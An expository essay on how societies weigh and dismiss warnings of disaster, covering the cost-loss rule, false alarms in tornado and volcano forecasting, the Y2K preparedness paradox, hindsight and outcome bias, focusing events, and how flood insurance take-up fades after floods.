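Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its cost and the loss it would prevent, as well as on how likely the disaster is. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L from a disaster with probability p. Taking the precaution always costs C, while going without it leads to an average loss of pL. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p is greater than C ÷ L.

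Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule, which weather forecasters have long used, to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers who run to help each lose an hour's work, at $10 an hour, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The threshold is $60 ÷ $600, or 10%. The boy should therefore shout even if he thinks there is only a 10% chance of a wolf, and up to 90% of his shouts could be false. In the story, the villagers stopped responding when about two-thirds of his shouts had been false.

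If the loss from an attack is 1,000 times the cost C of preparing for one, the threshold is 0.1%, well below the 1.8% of the analysts' warnings that come true. Responding to all 5,085 warnings would cost 5,085C and prevent losses of 90,000C. If the loss were only 50 times the cost, the threshold would be 2%, and the leader should ignore the same warnings. So one cannot tell whether a dismissal was justified without knowing what the warner wanted people to do. Before 2001 the evidence about aircraft was too weak to justify grounding flights, but it might well have justified stronger cockpit doors.

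In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) uses similar reasoning to explain why bodies overreact. Vomiting, pain and anxiety do little harm compared with what an undetected poison or predator could do, so evolution should favour defences that often go off needlessly.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested the rule on volcanoes, using computer forecasts based on past seismic records. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five causes a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. Closing the island whenever the forecast passed a fairly low threshold would have cut total costs by more than 30%. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, the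 system would have reduced losses by about 90% despite 40 false alarms. That result comes from a single eruption whose date the researchers knew, and it assumes that officials would have closed the trails every time. Officials would also have had trouble seeing the benefit at the time. Towards the end of the record from Mount Ruapehu, where two small eruptions hurt nobody, the precautions had cost more than doing nothing would have.

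Precautions can be expensive and disruptive. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated about 70,000 people from around the volcano La Soufrière for months, and the great eruption they feared never came. Precautions can also fail, wholly or in part. If a precaution would prevent only half of the loss, the disaster must be twice as likely to justify taking it as it would if the precaution prevented all of the loss.

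The rule works least well for speculative catastrophes, because nobody can look up p, and L may be enormous. Someone who claims that all of humanity is at stake can use the rule to demand almost any sacrifice, even if the odds of catastrophe are one in a billion. But the sacrifice might just as easily cause some other catastrophe, and at such low odds nobody can say which is more likely. The rule is useful only when some evidence, such as a tsunami deposit or a failed test, shows that the danger is more than merely conceivable.

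Examining a warning costs much less than acting on it in full. If a study would settle whether a danger is real, it is worth doing when the probability of the danger is at least roughly the cost of the study divided by the loss. In 2008, the company that owned the Fukushima plant might have been able to defend not building a very high sea wall, but it would have found it much harder to defend not examining the evidence of the ancient tsunami. People who refuse to examine a warning therefore need a stronger excuse than people who examine it and decide to do nothing. Ridicule is a poor excuse because people usually use it instead of examining the warning.

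### The warnings that histories leave out

A historian of the imaginary agency will probably start with its 100 attacks and leave out the 4,995 false alarms. Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, and it may make the warnings look reliable and the leaders look foolish. Analysts warned of 90 of the attacks, so the probability that a warning preceded an attack was 90%. The leaders needed to know how likely an attack was after a warning. They received 5,085 warnings, so that probability was 1.8%. Turner's inquiry reports and Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras were also selected on the outcome.

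Ben Landau-Taylor collects some of the missing cases in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a Palladium essay on forecasts that industrial technology would destroy civilisation. After the First World War many politicians expected the next war to do it. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that aircraft would be responsible when the next war came and "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be". Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but the war killed around 7% of Europe's population, by Landau-Taylor's estimate about the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and Europe rebuilt.

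In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines killed several million people in that decade. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown faster.

Landau-Taylor also counts *The Limits to Growth* (1972) as a failure. In this book, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to argue that growth in population and industry would run up against shortages and pollution. He is right that metals and fuels are more abundant now than many of its readers expected. But in the model's main scenario the collapse comes in the twenty-first century, so it is too early to count that forecast as a failure. Landau-Taylor explains that rivers and city air became cleaner because most wealthy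 countries made industry install filters and treatment plants during the 1970s. If so, it is also doubtful that the pollution forecasts failed, since the people who made them may have been right about what would happen without these controls.

He thinks the public loses interest in each predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument for it. He counts the fear of artificial intelligence as the latest example and leaves open how widely it will spread. His list is a useful corrective to lists of people whose correct warnings were ignored, but it has its own selection problem, because he chose famous forecasts that did not come true. It also cannot include a correct forecast of human extinction, since nobody would be alive to record it. Philosophers disagree about how much survivors can infer from having survived. Predictions of famine or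 exhausted mines are fairer tests, because people would have been there to record the outcome either way.

A fair estimate of how often to trust warnings requires a list of predictions, including obscure ones, compiled before the outcomes were known. Weather services keep such lists, which is one reason much of the best evidence on false alarms concerns tornadoes.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

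The cost-loss rule assumes that people will keep responding after many false alarms. Roulston and Smith also worked out what forecasters should do if people do not. In their simplest model, forecasts of every probability from 0 to 100% are equally common, and the forecaster issues a warning whenever the probability passes a threshold t. The share of the public that obeys also equals t, so more people obey when the threshold is higher. If precautions cost almost nothing, the warnings prevent a share of the harm equal to t(1 − t²). A threshold of 1% would prevent 1% of the harm. The best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, which would prevent 38%. The British Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

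Roulston and Smith chose that relation between false alarms and obedience because it was simple, and noted that researchers understood the real one poorly. When they modelled rare events and a public with little patience for false alarms, raising the warning threshold reduced costs by less than 5%. The case for warning people less often therefore depends on how quickly false alarms make people stop obeying warnings.

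*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the clearest evidence that false alarms make people less likely to act on later warnings. It compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other influences on casualties. Where the false-alarm ratio (the share of warnings that no tornado followed) was higher by one standard deviation, a typical difference between areas, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. Deaths are better evidence than opinions because they reflect what people did when a tornado was coming. But false-alarm ratios aren't randomly assigned, so an unmeasured difference between places could explain part of the result.

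A survey about the same danger pointed the other way. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, questioned about 4,160 adults in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of tornado warnings in their area were false alarms, but the actual figure averaged 87% in their counties and is about 75% nationally. Their guesses did not correlate with the actual rates, and the actual rates did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or other precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief; 58% agreed they would be more likely to listen next time, though 38% agreed they would second-guess the next warning.

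Lim and colleagues relied on what people remembered and expected of themselves, and people like to think they are prudent. Nearly a third of the respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study. An earlier telephone survey of 804 people, which they discuss, also found that people did not know their county's ratio, but respondents in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without counting them, as the students who pressed buttons learned from their draws.

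Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect of false alarms in an experiment with forecasts of freezing weather. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), participants who received more false alarms trusted the advice less and made worse decisions, but the researchers considered false alarms only a "subtle" cause of people ignoring the advice. Telling people the probability of freezing improved their decisions more than reducing the number of false alarms did. In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people conducted soon afterwards. Most were still willing to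 follow alerts, although they were less forgiving of a false earthquake alert than of a false missile alert.

The studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, mainly when they are frequent, but that the public does not stop heeding warnings after a few of them. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a UCL Warning Research Centre briefing for people who run warning systems, takes the more pessimistic view that high false-alarm ratios weaken precautions over time, but it also recommends openness about errors to keep trust.

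These findings may not carry over to warnings of unprecedented catastrophe. A tornado warning comes with a dark sky, expires within the hour, and is issued by an office that also gets many forecasts right. Someone who predicts the end of civilisation has no such record. The closest parallel may be an individual adviser whose reputation depends on one prediction. In May 1973 Israel's military command thought an attack by its neighbours fairly likely, and none came. Betts learned from the strategist Michael Handel that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues as a result. In October Elazar was right that Israel was in danger, but he could not persuade them.

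### Disasters that somebody prevented

Some forecasts listed as failures turned out wrong because people believed them. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's observation that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because he has lost the advantage of surprise, their success will look like a mistake. This is the preparedness paradox, and its most disputed example is the millennium bug.

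Early programmers stored years as two digits to save space, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. The fault was already causing failures by 1997, when a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his cash registers because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, while some commentators predicted power cuts and empty shops. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

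Many programmers concluded that their work had succeeded. They had found thousands of faults in testing, and some that they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages after the new year, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. But Quiggin points to the countries that did little. Italy and South Korea started late and spent far less than Britain or the United States, yet they also avoided serious disruption, as did many small firms that had done nothing.

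Defenders of the Y2K spending reply that countries that started late depended less on computers and benefited from other people's repairs, since a software company that corrects its program for American customers has corrected it for Italians as well. This is a fair point about banks and large software systems, but it does not justify the forecasts of general collapse. If those had been right, poorly prepared countries should have had at least some long power cuts or failed telephone networks, and they did not. Many faults were also cheap to fix once they appeared. Repairs to the most important systems were probably worth the money, while much of the checking elsewhere probably was not. Some of this was clear beforehand. Canada, Japan and New York State began their 2000 financial years on 1 April 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle dates in 2000 nine months early, and they had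 little trouble. By then a careful official could have justified cutting spending on minor systems.

Hans Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when the worst does not occur, because people make a prophecy of doom to keep it from coming true (quoted in Dupuy, *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*). This fits the programmers well, and no doubt some of the people who warned about smog and polluted rivers. Applied without limits, his argument would protect everyone, including Baldwin and Ehrlich, because any false prophet could say that his listeners had saved themselves.

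Dupuy distinguishes a conditional forecaster from a prophet, who announces the one future that will happen. Bison Futé, the French road-traffic service, forecasts the traffic jams that will form if drivers do not change their plans. When drivers stay at home and the jam does not form, nobody thinks the service was wrong. One can test its forecasts by looking at roads where drivers ignored the advice. Warnings about the millennium bug were also conditional, so Italy's experience counts as evidence about them.

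Dupuy directs this argument against the French "collapsologists", who predict the end of industrial society. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain within a few years of 2030 and that people could alter its course only marginally. Dupuy objects that such certainty discourages efforts to prevent a disaster, just as complacency does. It also means that if industrial society is still working in the late 2030s, Cochet will not be able to use Jonas's excuse and credit his warning. Ehrlich could not use it either, because he had written that no emergency programme would prevent the famines.

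## Alarm and hindsight in the months after an event

*Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005) reports that the New York Times published 51 articles on terrorism in the first eight months of 2001, 393 in 2002 and 234 in 2003. Monthly coverage was about five times as high in 2002 as before the September 2001 attacks, then fell by 40% in 2003. Insurers reacted more sharply. Before the attacks, Chicago's airports paid $125,000 for $750 million of cover. Afterwards they could get only $150 million, for $6.9 million, so each dollar of cover cost about 275 times as much.

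When public attention is high after an event, governments can do things they could not do before. Within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress created a federal agency to screen passengers and required airlines to strengthen cockpit doors.

### Which disasters lead to new laws

Not every disaster has this effect. In *After Disaster*, the American political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, including some that changed little. Congress had been unable to agree on a law about oil spills for fourteen years, but it passed one the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989 and spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to much less legislation. Birkland explains the difference partly by what people could see, since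 television showed the oil but the harm from Three Mile Island was intangible. The politics of nuclear power were also already so polarised that the accident persuaded few people to change sides.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field. Interest groups then mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. The result depends heavily on who was already working in the field. Earthquake scientists and engineers had formed a group with proposals for research and building codes. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, so after a storm Congress tended to discuss little besides relief payments.

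An event therefore supplies only part of what a new law needs. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the political scientist John Kingdon's scheme, in which people must recognise a problem, experts must have a workable solution, and the political mood must favour it. A disaster can make people recognise a problem overnight, but a good solution may take years to develop. This gives experts a reason to study a danger that most people dismiss, because their plan will be ready if the public ever pays attention. It also means that anyone with an old proposal will argue that the disaster calls for it, whether or not it would have helped.

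The economist Anthony Downs described how attention to a problem rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972). His cycle, which ARRC's *The Issue-Attention Cycle* applies to climate change, has five stages:

1. Before the public notices, a bad situation exists and may alarm experts, but few other people care about it.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after a dramatic event, together with euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem quickly.
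3. People realise what a solution would cost, including the sacrifices it would demand from those who benefit from the present arrangements.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged, frightened or bored.
5. The problem settles into a long period of little attention and occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that people set up during the second stage often survive.

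The first stage corresponds to the dismissal of warnings. Downs expected this sequence mainly for problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are not exciting in themselves. A terrorist attack fits these conditions badly, since it is exciting and hardly anyone benefits from it. His account of the second stage has held up better than his exact number of stages. In the United States, officials have usually created and reorganised agencies during the period of greatest public concern about a subject or in the period just after.

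### The people who drove

Alarm also changes what individuals do. After September 2001 many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, although driving is more dangerous. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal crashes on American roads in the last three months of 2001 with the same months of previous years. He estimated that the switch from flying had caused 353 additional deaths. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* pointed out that this was more than the 266 people who died on the four aircraft. When Gigerenzer later extended the comparison to a full year, he found that crashes had exceeded the baseline in every month and estimated about 1,500 deaths. Traffic on interstate highways, the roads that best replace a flight, had also risen for a year.

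The estimate of extra deaths depends a good deal on the baseline. Other researchers projected the January to August 2001 trend forward and estimated 1,018 extra deaths for the same three months, nearly three times Gigerenzer's 353. About 42,000 people died on American roads that year, so 353 is a rise of only about 3% for the quarter, and weather or drinking could change the total by a similar amount.

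A critic reused Gigerenzer's title, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, and added the question "An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?" The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from population totals. The totals show that people flew less, drove more and died more often on the roads, but not that the people who died would otherwise have flown. The rise in interstate traffic makes Gigerenzer's explanation more likely, but only records of individual journeys could settle the question.

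On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* examined train travel, road traffic and fatal accidents in the following months. Spaniards avoided trains, as Americans had avoided flying, but road deaths did not rise. Fear of a dread risk therefore does not always cause deaths indirectly. The American estimate is good evidence that it can, although nobody knows the number of deaths to within a few hundred.

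### Remembering the past with the outcome in mind

While people are following a disaster, they also revise their idea of how likely it had been. Baruch Fischhoff, then a doctoral student in Jerusalem, was the first to measure this properly. He writes in *Hindsight bias* that he took the idea partly from Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander there, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

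For the experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on events they were unlikely to know. One described the start of a war in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Others described racial unrest in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes. One group, chosen at random, estimated the probability of each outcome without learning what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with a last sentence announcing one of the outcomes as the true one, which for three of the groups was false. These are the average estimates for the Gurkha war, from groups of 20 students:

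| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the events, and in all of them students who thought the outcome had happened gave higher estimates, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome they read also affected which facts they thought important. Students who read that the British had won thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave this little weight.

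Some of this could be sensible learning, since an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff therefore asked a second set of students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. A third set, asked to guess the answers of students who did not know the outcome, overestimated by 8.7 points. The students could not disregard what they knew, and they overestimated how well others could have foreseen the outcome.

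Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism", but his data support a weaker claim than Dupuy's view that people find a disaster inevitable once it has happened. Only 2.1% of the students who learned an outcome gave it a probability of 100%. Most thought it had been more likely than it had seemed, but that things could still have gone otherwise.

### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a person who doesn't in about 61 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if there were no bias. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and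 Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, which is about the same size. The effect was larger for quiz questions, such as the length of a river, than for real events or case histories, and larger for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones. The bias may therefore be smaller than average after a catastrophe, which is both a real event and a very bad one.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a d of 0.60, above the average in the literature. In Brazil, Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people and found no significant difference, and a d of only 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*,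 an entry in an online record of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024. That study's title and design are so close to the Brazilian study's that the two may share data. Hindsight bias is probably real, but short passages about little-known wars do not always produce it.

Better evidence about disasters comes from people whose earlier estimates were recorded. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) surveyed 973 Americans in November 2001, asking them to estimate risks such as their chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) followed up with respondents about a year later. Their judgements had changed, but they did not realise it. After a year without another attack, they remembered having been less worried than they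 had been.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser found what may be the same error in the other direction. Between 2002 and 2004 they asked students at Harvard and the Wharton business school how their estimate of the risk of future attacks compared with their estimate before September 2001. More than half said that it had not risen. That is hard to believe, because an unexpected attack should raise anyone's estimate steeply. In their simple model, someone who puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 200 each month should raise it to about 1 in 19 after one happens. They concluded that many students remembered their earlier estimates as higher than they had been. They had no record of those estimates, though, and some students may have thought that new security measures had brought the risk back down. Students who reported no rise were less willing to accept racial or other demographic profiling in airport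 screening when the alternative was a longer wait for everyone.

People who wrongly remember having expected the attack, and who later forget how much it frightened them, will remember a past that resembles the present. Their failure to notice that they have changed may be part of what looks like adjustment to a disaster.

### Why it happens

Fischhoff thought that people absorb an outcome into everything else they know about a situation as soon as they hear it, so easily that they do not notice and cannot undo it. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a more recent paper, builds on an experiment that fits this explanation well. People who learned the true values for some objects misremembered their earlier guesses about other objects of the same kind, and their estimates for new objects improved. On this account, the bias is a side effect of learning, so people who learn a lot from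 a disaster should find it especially hard to remember what it was like not to know.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, separate three beliefs that people often confuse. People may misremember a forecast ("I said it would happen"), think that events had to turn out as they did ("It had to happen"), or think that they could have predicted them ("I knew it would happen"). The first belief comes mostly from ordinary memory processes. The second comes from explaining the event, and a better explanation makes the outcome seem more inevitable. A surprising event can produce a strong bias if people find a satisfying explanation, and a weak one if they don't. The third is affected by how easy the event feels to explain. People asked for two reasons why something happened showed more bias than people asked for ten, apparently because the second group struggled to think of ten and took the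 difficulty as a sign that the event had been unlikely.

Hindsight can distort people's memory of their forecasts without convincing them that the event was foreseeable. In the summer of 2020, Giroux, Derksen and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, asked people in Canada and the United States to forecast cases and deaths in six countries. About two months later, 175 of them learned the real figures and recalled their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. Yet they still rated the pandemic itself as unforeseeable, although slightly less so than before, and the Americans thought that it could have been avoided. The first survey took place after the pandemic had begun, so it is not known what the same people would have said in 2019.

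### "Nobody could have known" and "everybody knew"

After a disaster, some people usually say that nobody could have foreseen it, while others say that it was foreseeable. When the United States was attacked in September 2001, the president and his national security adviser said that nobody could have imagined or predicted the attacks. Some newspapers reported that officials had ignored the possibility of such an attack. People's motives help to explain why both claims spread. According to Roese and Vohs, people who felt in control of something that went badly, such as a project at work, tend to say that they could never have seen it coming, which helps them avoid blame. Bystanders, such as the supporters of a losing candidate, tend to say that they knew it would happen, which gives them credit for good judgement. Most of this research concerns ordinary disappointments, so applying it to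 governments is an inference, though a natural one.

Officials and companies that were responsible for safety benefit from the claim that nobody could have known, as does everyone who laughed at the warnings. The claim that everybody knew suits their political opponents, the victims' lawyers, and people who had given a warning, including those who had given many wrong ones. Money is often at stake, because courts in many countries judge a defendant by what he could reasonably have known at the time. Victims can have reasons to favour either claim. The families of the dead may want someone held responsible, while a survivor who ignored an evacuation order may take comfort in thinking that no one could have known.

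An Italian trial shows how hard it is to separate hindsight bias from fair criticism. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila, six days after a group of scientists and an official had met to assess the danger. Prosecutors argued that the group had given residents false reassurance, not that anyone should have predicted the earthquake. In 2012 a court sentenced the group's members to six years in prison for manslaughter, but an appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) treats the case as an example of hindsight bias, with the court expecting the group to have known more than it could. However, a court can judge whether the group gave false reassurance from what the scientists knew in the week before the earthquake.

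Both stories blur the difference between foreseeing a kind of disaster and forecasting a particular one. Before September 2001 officials could foresee that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, and some did, but nobody connected clues such as the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui to the actual plot. If nobody could have known, there seems to be no reason to examine why cockpit doors were weak. If everybody knew, the remedy seems to be to punish the people who did nothing, but their successors inherit the same offices, reporting lines and flood of unreliable warnings. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's lesson from Pearl Harbor, to "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it", and to make plans that work without certainty.

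He also argued that hindsight weakens learning more directly. People test their understanding of the world by noticing when events surprise them, so if they remember few surprises, they see little reason to change their minds. This idea is plausible and popular, but the evidence for it is limited. Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no empirical evidence that hindsight bias makes people more confident in later decisions, although researchers had long assumed that it does. Roese and Vohs, however, cite an experiment in which a procedure meant to encourage hindsight made people more willing to repeat a bet on a horse race.

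### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely an event was, while outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome. In a 1966 study that McGraw and colleagues describe, people blamed a driver more when an accident did more harm, even though the driver's behaviour was the same. Dupuy's example of a drunk driver raises the same problem in ethics.

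McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, studied the blame that officials face for failing to prevent terrorist attacks. In one study, 111 Princeton students said how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on landmarks such as the Empire State Building. They blamed it more for an attack with a hijacked aircraft than for one with a truck bomb, although the death tolls were the same and they thought the truck bomb more likely. In another study, 180 adults rated 12 possible attacks, and half of the adults saw a ranking of how likely each attack was. The ranking led people to give likelier attacks higher budget priority, but it did not change how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent each one.

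The attacks were imagined and the groups were small, with about 18 people giving each kind of rating. If the result holds for real attacks, an official who spends money on the most likely dangers will get no credit for it after an unlikely attack, and so has a reason to prepare for whichever attack would bring the most blame. For most speculative catastrophes, officials may instead have a reason not to prepare. If the danger does not materialise during an official's term, there is no outcome to judge, so he is never blamed for neglecting it.

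The result of a decision can be evidence of how carefully it was made. Suppose careful and careless managers are equally common, and disaster follows 1% of careful decisions and 3% of careless ones. After a disaster, the chance that the manager was careless rises from 50% to 75%. After a safe outcome it falls only to 49.5%, which is why a run of safe shuttle flights was such weak evidence about NASA's managers. A disaster is a good reason to open an investigation. Once investigators have established what the manager knew and did, the result is no further evidence of whether the decision was careful, and counting it again is outcome bias.

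### What investigators can do

In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, Fischhoff (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but thinks that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might reduce it. The technique with the most support is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs describe a study in which physicians who had to give a reason for each of several possible diagnoses showed less bias after learning the right one. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three alternatives, since someone who struggles to think of a tenth may conclude that the real outcome was bound to happen. Even this advice is uncertain, because Guilbault and colleagues found no less bias in studies that had tried to reduce it, and an intensive procedure failed to correct the Americans who had misremembered their fear of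 terrorism.

Records guard against hindsight more dependably than a conscious effort to ignore the outcome. In Medical News Today (2005), Fischhoff advised people judging past decisions to look for historical records instead of trusting their memories. For an investigator, that means collecting everything that was on an official's desk in the week of the decision, including the reports that came to nothing, and noting when each one arrived. An investigator who reads only the memos that mentioned the eventual disaster will overestimate how foreseeable it was, as the participants in Fischhoff's experiment did.

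His design also suggests a stricter test. An inquiry could give experts who do not know the case the file with the outcome removed, and ask what they would have done. This could work for an accident at a chemical plant or a hospital, but not for a famous catastrophe. Viscusi and Zeckhauser could not construct a believable scenario in which people had never heard of the attacks on the World Trade Center. In such cases an inquiry can look for similar decisions that ended well, and ask whether it would have criticised those too.

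## How a catastrophe becomes ordinary

In the year after a large flood, Americans in affected areas buy more flood insurance than before. Nine years later, purchases have fallen back to their earlier level, although the river is as likely to flood as before.

There are several possible reasons for this. Some people forget the flood, or move away and sell the house to someone who never saw it. Others remember it well but are less afraid, or have come to expect floods in a normal year. But a precaution that has become routine can outlast the fear.

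### Flood insurance

Ordinary American home insurance does not cover floods, so households decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. The government bases the price on flood-plain maps and does not raise it after a house floods. A change in the number of policies is therefore good evidence of a change in how people see the danger.

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed 10,841 communities from 1990 to 2007, when 92% of the counties he studied had at least one flood that the president declared a disaster. For each flood, he compared the number of flood insurance policies per person in the surrounding years with that in the year before the flood. He allowed for permanent differences between communities and for anything that affected a whole state in a particular year. The remaining change is the effect of the flood, provided that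 chance decides which communities flood in a given year.

Gallagher found no trend in flood insurance take-up before a flood. Take-up was 8% higher in the flood year and 9% higher the year after, then declined steadily. After nine years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. When the same place flooded again, take-up rose and fell in the same way. These increases were from a low level. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance.

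Flooded communities bought more insurance afterwards, but the increase was no larger after expensive floods than after less costly ones. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more. Their increase was about a third as large, whether or not the two places had similar histories of flooding. Local stations in flooded markets ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Viewers seem to have treated the news as a reminder that floods happen rather than as information about their own risk.

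A homeowner who used the whole record would hardly react to one more flood. Gallagher shows this with a standard formula for learning a probability from yes-or-no events. Someone who has seen S floods in t years estimates the yearly chance as

(S + α) ÷ (t + α + β)

where α and β represent what the person believed at the start. If α is 1 and β is 9, the starting belief carries as much weight as ten years of records with one flood in them. To allow for forgetting, he gives each past year less weight as it recedes, multiplying it by a number δ for every year that has passed. If δ is 0.8, a flood counts as 1 in the year it happens, 0.8 a year later and 0.64 the year after that. The dry years shrink at the same rate.

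Suppose two towns have each had five floods in fifty years, and only one of them floods in year 51. Residents of both start with a prior belief equivalent to one flood in ten years. If they forget nothing, those in the flooded town put the yearly risk at 7 ÷ 61, or 11.5%, and those in the dry town at 6 ÷ 61, or 9.8%. After nine more years without a flood in either town, the estimates are 10.0% and 8.6%. If each year instead counts only 0.8 times as much as the year after it (δ = 0.8), the weighted years add up to about 5, so the denominator stays at about 15. The new flood then adds 1 ÷ 15, or 6.7 percentage points, to the estimate at first, and 0.8⁹ ÷ 15, or 0.9 points, after nine years.

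| | Gap between the towns in the flood year | Gap nine years later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten (δ = 1) | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Older years count less (δ = 0.8) | 6.7 points | 0.9 points |

The 0.8 is only an illustration, but Gallagher reached the same conclusion when he ran both versions on the real flood histories. People who forgot nothing would have reacted less to a flood than homeowners did, but for longer. The best-fitting version always had δ below 1.

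Some of this decline may reflect people moving rather than forgetting. He also tried a version of the model in which nobody forgets but residents count only the years they have lived in the county, with 5.5% of people moving in each year. That version also fitted for many starting beliefs. Insurance fell back quickly in communities whose population was growing and stayed high in those that were shrinking, as one would expect if newcomers were responsible. But counties with many newcomers did not differ reliably from counties with few. At 5.5% a year, about 60% of the people who lived through a flood would still be there nine years later. If they had all kept their policies, more than half of the rise in insurance should have remained, so some of them probably dropped their insurance.

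In an article for general readers, Gallagher (2014) compares floods with a cluster of cancer cases. House buyers near the cluster seem to have taken account of every case, but all the cases occurred within three years. Past floods are spread over decades, and homeowners made poor use of information about the older ones, even though official maps summarise the risk.

### Weather that stops being news

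People can stop noticing a warming climate without forgetting any particular event, because it changes the conditions they live in. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, estimated how quickly this happens. From 2.18 billion Twitter messages posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, they counted those about weather in each county and week. People commented on the weather more when the temperature was unusual for the place and season, but less when the same unusual temperatures had recurred year after year. Weeks 3°C colder than the 1981–1990 average drew no extra comment in counties that had experienced them for more than five years in a row.

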